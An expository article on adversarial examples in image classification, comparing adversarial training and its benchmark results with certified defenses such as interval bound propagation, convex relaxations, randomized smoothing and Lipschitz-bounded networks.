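# Adversarial training and certified defenses: the dispute over the robustness gap

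## Two ways to measure whether a classifier resists attack

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers have developed two main families of defense. In adversarial training, developers train the network on attacked versions of its training images, then test it by attacking it again. Certified defenses produce networks for which a computer can prove, image by image, that no change up to a stated size alters the answer. The attack-based test gives much higher scores than the proof-based one. Researchers disagree about what the difference means, and much of that disagreement depends on what each score measures.

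The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for tiny changes to photographs that would make AlexNet, a leading object-recognition network of the time, assign them to a chosen class. After changes that are hard to see, AlexNet labeled a set of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich", though it had classified them all correctly before. Random noise is far less harmful. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, classification was still 51% accurate under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. Accuracy fell to 0% under distortions about one-sixteenth as large that were computed for the particular network. Tests with random noise therefore reveal little about the worst case, which is what an attacker looks for.

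### Datasets and budgets

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of labeled images. CIFAR-10 holds color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with 10,000 images set aside for testing. ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually receive each photograph at about 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet image of that size consists of about 150,000.

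A claim of robustness needs a threat model, the set of changes that an attacker may make. The usual threat model allows any change up to a fixed size, called the budget and written ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, adopted the budgets that most papers use: 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet in the ℓ∞ norm, and 0.5 on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm.

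The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to eight steps in either direction, or about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change every value by a little over two steps, or a single value by about 127. Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids, so a score under one norm does not carry over to the other.

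The field chose these budgets so that the correct label should stay the same throughout the allowed set. Much smaller changes can fool an undefended network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled an ImageNet classifier with a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the best-known picture, a panda classified as a gibbon. Croce and colleagues regard robustness to such changes as necessary but not sufficient, since real attackers need not stay within a norm bound.

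### The worst case inside the budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of robust training as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the change and θ the parameters of the network. L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and E is the average over images drawn from the same source as the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that gives the highest loss on each image. The trainer then looks for parameters that minimize the average of these highest losses. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the share of images for which some allowed change produces a wrong answer, and the remaining share is the true robust accuracy.

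Nobody can compute that inner maximum efficiently for neural networks in general. Most image networks contain units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If each ReLU's behavior were known in advance, the network would reduce to linear equations, which linear programming handles quickly. But a small change to the image can switch some ReLUs from one behavior to the other, and n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is a 91-digit number for 300 ReLUs.

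Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave an argument that no shortcut works in every case. Whether some allowed input can drive a ReLU network to a given output is, they argued, an NP-complete question. Their proof builds a network out of a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each offering three conditions of which at least one must hold, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Let each variable be an input to the network, 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU is then enough to evaluate a clause:

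1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This equals 1 if any of the three conditions q holds and 0 if none does. The sum over all clauses can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that could always tell quickly which outputs a network can reach could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in the class NP. Nobody knows a fast method that works for the whole class.

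Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a flaw in the original proof. Network inputs are real numbers, and the component meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 let other values through. They repaired the proof and showed that the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it also stays hard for networks only four neurons wide. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows that checking ℓ∞ robustness takes only polynomial time for a purely linear network.

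NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved robustness at several inputs of a 300-ReLU network that gives collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. The time depended heavily on the radius. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1. Competitive image classifiers have far more ReLUs, and a CIFAR-10 evaluation covers up to 10,000 images.

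In practice, researchers estimate the worst-case loss, and each kind of estimate errs in a known direction. An attack such as PGD (repeated small steps that raise the loss) tries some of the allowed changes and keeps the worst it finds. The loss it reaches cannot exceed the true maximum and may fall well short of it. Adversarial training uses such an attack in place of the inner maximum, so it minimizes an underestimate of the worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A relaxation errs in the other direction. It replaces the set of values the network can produce with a larger, simpler set that contains them, so the maximum over that set is at least as high as the true one. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) study training methods that minimize this overestimate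 instead.

### From losses to accuracies

When one counts correct answers instead of losses, the order reverses. Take one network, one test set and one budget. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change alters a given prediction, and it is sound if it never certifies a prediction that some allowed change could alter. With a sound verifier, every image that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies is truly robust. No attack can break a truly robust image, because there is no adversarial example to find. Hence:

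certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves stable. Both conditions matter because a prediction can be stable but wrong. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly under a stated set of attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) explains that for randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy only with high probability.

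Suppose a network is tested on 1,000 images. Attacks break 380 of them, including those the network gets wrong even when unaltered. A verifier proves 420 correct and stable. Both the attacks and the verifier fail on the remaining 200. Later, a stronger attack breaks 50 of those 200, and a better verifier then proves 80 more of them correct and stable.

| Invented figures | Broken by attack | Proved safe | Neither | Certified accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
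|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation | 380 | 420 | 200 | 42% | 62% |
| After a stronger attack | 430 | 420 | 150 | 42% | 57% |
| After a better verifier | 430 | 500 | 70 | 50% | 57% |

All three rows describe the same network, whose true robust accuracy must lie between 50% and 57%. The rows differ only in how much we know about that accuracy. A complete verifier, which always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, would empty the "neither" column if it had time to finish. An incomplete verifier may stop without an answer for an image, which is not evidence that an adversarial example exists.

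Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound that can fall whenever someone invents a better attack. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) therefore stress in *Is Certifying ℓ_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that it depends on the date of the test and the attacks used. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each applied only to the images that withstood the earlier ones. The ranking also records lower scores from other attacks. For the model at the top of an early CIFAR-10 list, one additional attack lowered the score from 66.58% to 66.56%, a difference of two images in 10,000. Croce and colleagues leave certified accuracy out of their ranking because, they argue, it often underestimates robustness by a wide margin, especially for networks not trained for certification.

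### Two meanings of "gap"

In the table, the difference between the last two columns is the share of images whose status is unknown for one network. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) gives real figures for BRONet-M, a network whose design limits how fast its output can change. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14), its certified accuracy is 69.9% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 76.1%. At 108/255 (about 0.42), they are 40.4% and 62.6%, so the share of images with unknown status grows from 6% to 22% as the budget triples.

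The robustness gap is a different comparison. It sets the best empirical robust accuracy that any network has achieved against the best certified accuracy that any network has achieved, for the same dataset and threat model, and the two records usually belong to different networks. Call the best attacked network A and the best certified network C. The gap is then the sum of three parts:

- the empirical robust accuracy of A minus its true robust accuracy, which is the amount by which attacks flatter A;
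- the true robust accuracy of A minus that of C, a real difference between the two networks, which could in principle have either sign;
- the true robust accuracy of C minus its certified accuracy, which is the amount by which proofs undersell C.

Better attacks reduce the first part and better proofs about C reduce the third. Neither touches the second.

The undecided share can be close to zero while the robustness gap is wide. The BRONet paper also lists a CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), a method that pushes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network. At ℓ∞ 8/255, its certified accuracy is 35.3% and its accuracy under attack is 35.4%, so better proofs could raise its certified accuracy by at most a tenth of a point. The strongest network in the RobustBench data that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed scores 75.28% under AutoAttack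 at the same budget. Closing a gap that wide would require building a more robust certifiable network, proving much more about the adversarially trained one, or finding attacks that lower its score.

### Robust and provable are separate properties

Brau and colleagues call robustness and certifiability "logically independent", and a linear classifier illustrates one half of this claim. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the strongest attack shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction that pushes the total toward the opposite sign. This moves the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No allowed change can push it further, so the prediction is stable exactly when the total is further from zero than that amount. The proof takes one line of arithmetic,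 and the three accuracies coincide.

The two measures can agree even when a classifier has almost no robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier of this type, whose robustness can be known exactly, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of the unaltered images and 99% of the images altered with a budget of 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and small changes to many of them add up to a large change in the classifier's output when they all push it in the same direction.

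A verifier can also fail to prove that a robust network is robust. For example, a toy network might have two identical neurons, each computing max(0, x), and an output that subtracts the second from the first. The output is always zero, so no change to the input can affect it. But if x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, a verifier that bounds each neuron separately calculates that each can range from 0 to 1, and so the output can range from −1 to 1. These bounds don't account for the two neurons always having the same value. A slower verifier that tracked the connection between them could prove the network robust. On many images, a large adversarially trained network may likewise be robust in a way the verifier can't prove, or it may have adversarial examples that no attack has found. The test results would be identical in both cases, because the attack fails and the verifier returns no answer.

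## The case for adversarial training

Developers who choose adversarial training accept this uncertainty in return for higher measured accuracy. Their case rests mostly on test results. The best-known adversarially trained network has kept nearly all of its measured robustness through years of stronger attacks, and later networks have scored much higher. Most of these later networks follow the training method that Mądry and colleagues proposed in 2017.

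### Training on attacks

Mądry and colleagues approximate the worst case with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack begins at a random point in the allowed set around an image x and repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same step α. If a value ends up more than ε from its original, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the unaltered image.

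During training, the program takes a batch of images, uses PGD to attack each one on the current network, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. It makes new attacks for every batch because updating the parameters can make earlier attacks ineffective. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two color levels each and limited the total change to eight levels.

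Lowering the loss on attacked images helps only if it also lowers the worst-case loss. The argument that it does relies on Danskin's theorem from optimization. If the loss varies smoothly with the parameters and exactly one allowed change δ* to the image x maximizes it, then the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*, and a small enough step against that gradient lowers both. Neural networks do not meet these conditions. ReLUs make the loss non-smooth, and PGD finds local maxima that may lie below the true one, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. Their appendix also extends the result to cases where several changes tie for the maximum, but the extension fails in general. For example, if one change gives a loss of 1 + θ and another gives 1 − θ, the worst-case loss is 1 + |θ|, and at θ = 0 a step against either gradient raises it. The theorem makes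 the method plausible, but the evidence that it works comes from experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD was missing much worse changes by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended with very similar losses and no outliers. The maxima the attack found lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, so it was not returning to one spot. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such "first-order" attacks. They compared this to cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing time. The conjecture remains unproved, and they note that isolated maxima with much higher losses could exist.

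Network size also mattered. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255 for a standard network and for a version with layers ten times as wide.

| Network and training | Unaltered images | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard width, PGD training | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
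| Wide, FGSM training | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

A network trained on FGSM images did better on them than on unaltered images but failed on every PGD image, because it had overfitted to one narrow kind of attack. With PGD training, widening the network added eight points of clean accuracy and two of robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". On MNIST, very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same digit for every image. Mądry and colleagues explain that a boundary that has to avoid a whole box around each image must be more complicated than one that only separates the images.

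### How the defense held up

Most rival defenses of the time did much worse under scrutiny. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses without proofs of robustness that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that don't help an attacker find adversarial examples even though the examples still exist. Some passed the image through an operation that has no usable gradient. Others added randomness, or ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

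Attackers could counter each trick. If a defense used an operation without a gradient, the attacker could run the real defense forward but substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients, a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If a defense used randomness, the attacker could average the gradient over many random draws. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of six defenses to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. The other two defenses, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a close variant, did not obfuscate gradients. Mądry's version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

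"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists warning signs of obfuscation, such as one-step attacks beating multi-step attacks, or random search finding adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Mądry and colleagues had already checked their own network for all of these signs.

None of this rules out a better attack. Athalye and colleagues say that one successful attack defeats a defense, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. The argument for proofs starts from that asymmetry. Supporters of adversarial training can reply that many people had reason to try to break the published networks of Mądry and colleagues, since, according to Croce and colleagues, testing new attacks on them became common practice.

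The standard test since 2020 has been AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced. It has four parts:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual cross-entropy loss;
- the same attack with a loss based on the differences between class scores, which rescaling the scores does not affect;
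- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which queries the network without using its gradients.

AutoAttack's mixture of attacks matters because a defense can make some of them fail badly while another still works. Its settings are the same for every network, so nobody has to tune them. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two percentage points below the 45.8% they first reported. This is good evidence that their PGD attack came close to the best available attack. The 44.04% is still an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and it provides little evidence about newer defenses that add other components to an adversarially trained network.

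### What ordinary training leaves in

The work described so far shows that adversarial training helps, but not why ordinary training fails. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that tiny changes can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

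E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if the correlation survives the attacker's best allowed change to every image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make its correlation with the correct label negative. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, so it doesn't favor an animal's ears over a faint pattern that people can't see.

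Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way, then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. A network trained on this set without any attacks did well on the original test images and kept a good part of its accuracy under attack. When they repeated the procedure using the features of an ordinary network, the resulting network was accurate on unaltered images but had almost no robustness.

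Another experiment used labels that look wrong. The researchers altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a new class, then labeled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labeled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labeled images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
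|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most striking, because every dog in that training set might be labeled a cat. A network that learned the visible features would call real dogs cats and do worse than chance. The actual network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned from the small alterations.

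In a 2019 discussion of the paper in the online journal Distill, Gabriel Goh found that when the new class is random, information about the new label that leaks into the robust features could account for a small amount of test accuracy. This leakage does not explain the fixed-class result, where the robust features point to the wrong answer. Goh also showed that the paper's definition of a useful non-robust feature includes odd cases, such as a combination of a robust feature and a useless one. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is too loose, but reply that networks trained only on such combinations would not have done well on normal images.

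Preetum Nakkiran raised a different problem by constructing adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features. They do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues agree that such examples exist and say that their paper does not exclude other causes of vulnerability. They maintain that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit useful features from Nakkiran's kind, which it calls "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions whether non-robust features are alien to people, suggesting that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers.

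The theory implies that more ordinary data can't replace the attacks used in adversarial training, because that data would contain the same fragile patterns. This isn't a reason to prefer attacks to proofs, however. Certified training also penalizes a network for relying on features that an attacker can reverse, and the experiments don't show whether a verifier can prove that the trained network is robust.

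### The records since 2018

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. The best robust accuracy had risen from the original 44.04% to 59.53% in 2019, 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. The 2024 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still ranks it first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% under AutoAttack, but the April leaderboard did not include that network.

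Much of the improvement came from synthetic training images. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million of them. Wu and colleagues tested the effect by training one of their smaller networks on different mixtures of original and synthetic images. The network withstood a 40-step PGD attack on 56.9% of test images when trained only on the original CIFAR-10 training images, and on 73.8% when trained with nine synthetic images for every original one.

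The leaderboard also shows that a later attack can lower a high AutoAttack score. *MeanSparse* (2024) modified the network of Bartoldson and colleagues by adding an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. This raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, the highest in the data that Bunzel used. An attack with BPDA, the technique from 2018, then lowered it to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's score. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench records a drop from 44.78% to 42.25% for the same reason. *MeanSparse* also reported a gain on ImageNet, from 59.56% to 62.12%, which these corrections make doubtful.

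A much larger ImageNet gain came from scale. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues cited evidence that adversarial training was difficult on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images and reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. To keep the computation manageable, they did most of the training on small images with one-step attacks, then finished briefly on full-sized images with three-step attacks. The network also beat earlier networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks by about 14 points under ℓ2 attacks, though it too had trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

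Certified methods are nearly absent from these rankings, partly because of the rules. RobustBench accepts only networks that have useful gradients, always give the same answer for the same image and do not solve an optimization problem for each image. Croce and colleagues argue that defenses without these properties often hinder attacks without becoming more robust, and that no standard test evaluates them reliably. The rule against randomness excludes randomized smoothing, although the RobustBench project acknowledges that smoothing provides real guarantees. Other certified networks are eligible, and the CIFAR-10 list includes one, with 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified accuracy. Certification does not improve a network's rank, so developers have little to gain from submitting certified networks.

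### Limits and costs

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far the present method could go. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with a formula:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain if both grew without limit. B and E depend on the quality of the images. The fit predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network took a little over 10²¹. These predictions assume current methods and are uncertain because they extrapolate across so many orders of magnitude. Bartoldson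 and colleagues conclude that progress needs better algorithms and architectures.

They then showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. In this small study, they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images is also about 90%. On roughly a tenth of the images, the original label no longer fitted what people saw. One altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to some people. The usual perturbation budget is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged, so these images are a fault in the test. A classifier that labelled images as people do would lose points on them, whether its developers had used attacks or proofs.

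Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, as one would expect if it makes networks give up useful features. Bunzel measured this loss for 186 networks from RobustBench. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, against 99.5% for the best ordinary network. On ImageNet the figures are 77.94% and 91.0%. Part of the difference arises because the ordinary networks have better architectures and more training data. When Bunzel compared networks only with ordinary ones of the same architecture, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, though these averages include many older and weaker defenses. The loss has been shrinking. The 2025 network of Wu and colleagues classifies 95.76% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, 3.7 points below the best ordinary network.

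## The case for certified defenses

A network that scores well against one attack may still fail against a better one. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked a handwritten 8 from MNIST using PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts, and the network still classified it correctly. An exhaustive search of the same set of allowed changes then found one that made the network classify the image as a 2.

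A proof covers every change within the budget, including those that no attack finds. Exhaustive search is too slow for large networks, so developers use quicker calculations, which fail to certify some robust images.

### Bounding every layer

With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, each pixel value can lie anywhere from ε below its original to ε above it. Interval bound propagation (IBP) turns these ranges into a range for every neuron in the first layer, uses those to calculate ranges for the second layer, and so on. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b. If μ holds the midpoints of the input ranges and r their half-widths, the output ranges have midpoints μ′ and half-widths r′:

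μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The output of a ReLU never falls as its input rises, so applying the ReLU to both ends of a range gives the new range. The image is certified if the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class. Computing these ranges takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

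The ranges always contain the true values but can be far too wide. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 in the earlier toy network, which subtracts one max(0, x) neuron from an identical one. Both neurons have midpoint ½ and half-width ½. The midpoints cancel, but the half-widths add to 1 because |W| discards the minus sign, so IBP gives the output a range of −1 to 1.

A convex relaxation keeps more information. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replace each ReLU by linear inequalities. If the input x lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, the output z can be anything that satisfies

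z ≥ 0,  z ≥ x,  z ≤ u(x − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. If x cannot change sign, the ReLU is a straight line and needs no approximation. In the example, x is never negative, so both neurons equal x and the relaxation gives the exact answer, 0. If x could range from −1 to 1, the triangle would allow each neuron any value from 0 to ½ at x = 0, and the computed range for the output would be −½ to ½.

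Finding the worst case under these inequalities means solving a linear program. This took about five minutes per example in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), and a tighter relaxation took about 25 minutes. Every linear program has a "dual" problem, and any valid solution to the dual gives a safe bound on the original. Instead of solving the program, Wong and Kolter compute one such dual solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network.

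Both methods depend heavily on training. On networks trained without regard to it, the linear-programming bound left more than 90% of images uncertified. The cause lies in the ReLUs that can switch. In a network trained for that bound, the allowed changes to a typical image could switch 20% of the ReLUs, compared with 75% in a network trained for a different bound. Gowal and colleagues train with a mixture of two losses:

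L = κ · loss(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores)

The worst-case scores combine the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest for the others. Training begins with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then slowly lowers κ to ½ and raises ε. This training made the crude IBP ranges fairly tight. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, it cut the lowest proven error rate from 3.67% to 2.23%, although the earlier methods used more sophisticated bounds.

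### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing ignores the inside of the network. It needs only the network's votes on noisy copies of the image, which the defender makes by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter considered a network that gives the leading class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. They proved that the majority answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

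R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula works because changing the image by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so a small change can reverse only some of the votes. With two classes, the worst possible network has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the leading class's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, at worst, a change of length 0.5 lowers the share from 90% to 61%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Since this is the worst case over all networks, the guarantee holds for a network of any size or design. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defense that worked on full-sized ImageNet photographs.

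Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues therefore classify 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to estimate its share, then put a cautious lower limit on that share into the formula. They allow at most a 0.1% chance per image that an unlucky sample makes this limit too high, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. Large radii need many samples even when every copy gets the same label, because n matching labels give a lower limit of only 0.001^(1/n). If all the labels match, 100 copies certify a radius of about 1.5σ and 100,000 certify about 3.8σ. On a graphics card of the time, certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image.

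### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Smoothing limits how quickly the vote can change as the image changes. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a similar limit built into its layers. If F(x) is the list of class scores for image x, then F has Lipschitz constant L when, for every pair of images,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Let m be the margin, the lead of the highest score over the second highest. With ℓ2 lengths, the prediction cannot change within a radius of

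R = m / (√2 · L)

The √2 appears because a single change can lower the highest score and raise the second-highest at the same time. With L = 1 and top scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the margin is 0.5 and the radius is about 0.35.

A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, yet a change of length 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with L = 1 was certified to keep its prediction under any change shorter than about 0.24.

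A network's Lipschitz constant, L, is at most the product of its layers' constants. This product is usually so large in an ordinary network that the certificates cover only tiny perturbations. Developers therefore restrict the weights, for example to orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without lengthening it, and train with a loss that rewards large margins. Once L is known, computing a certificate takes a single run of the network. This approach rules out some useful components, such as standard attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant.

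### What a proof adds

Attacks broke most of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues tested, and Mangal and colleagues argue that proofs end this contest between attackers and defenders. If no change within the budget alters an image's correct label, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within that budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The bound applies to images from the same source as the test set, with a small sampling error because the test set is finite. For 10,000 images, a standard inequality puts that error below about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence.

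Proponents of certified defenses also argue that developers should build certification into training, because verifying an ordinary adversarially trained network afterwards is slow. In a 2021 competition, leading verifiers could need five minutes per case to settle up to 80% of cases on one small network.

A deployed system can also try to certify each prediction, and decline to answer or refer the image to a person when it cannot. Suppose an incoming image has a certificate of radius ε and an attacker could have changed it by at most ε. The original image then lies inside the certified region, so the attack did not change the network's answer.

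An attacker can still stop a system that rejects uncertified images from answering. An attack can move an image with a certified radius of exactly ε right beside the boundary, where the system's answer is unchanged but the certified radius is almost zero. The original image needs a certified radius of 2ε to guarantee a radius of ε after the attack. The system may therefore answer far fewer attacked images than its certified accuracy at ε suggests.

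### Accuracy, robustness and proof together

Certified networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Mangal and colleagues deny that this trade-off is unavoidable. They rely on a theorem from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, and a later extension. For two classes, A and B, the idea fits in a few lines. Let d_A(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible image of class A, define d_B(x) in the same way, and let

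f(x) = ½ · (d_B(x) − d_A(x))

Suppose f(x) is the distance from x to the nearest image of class B minus the distance to the nearest image of class A, divided by two. The classifier answers A when f is positive and B when it is negative. Moving x by some length changes each distance by at most that length, so f has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the classes are at least 2ε apart, f is at least ε on every image of class A and at most −ε on every image of class B. The classifier therefore labels every image correctly, and the value of f proves that it is robust to any change shorter than ε.

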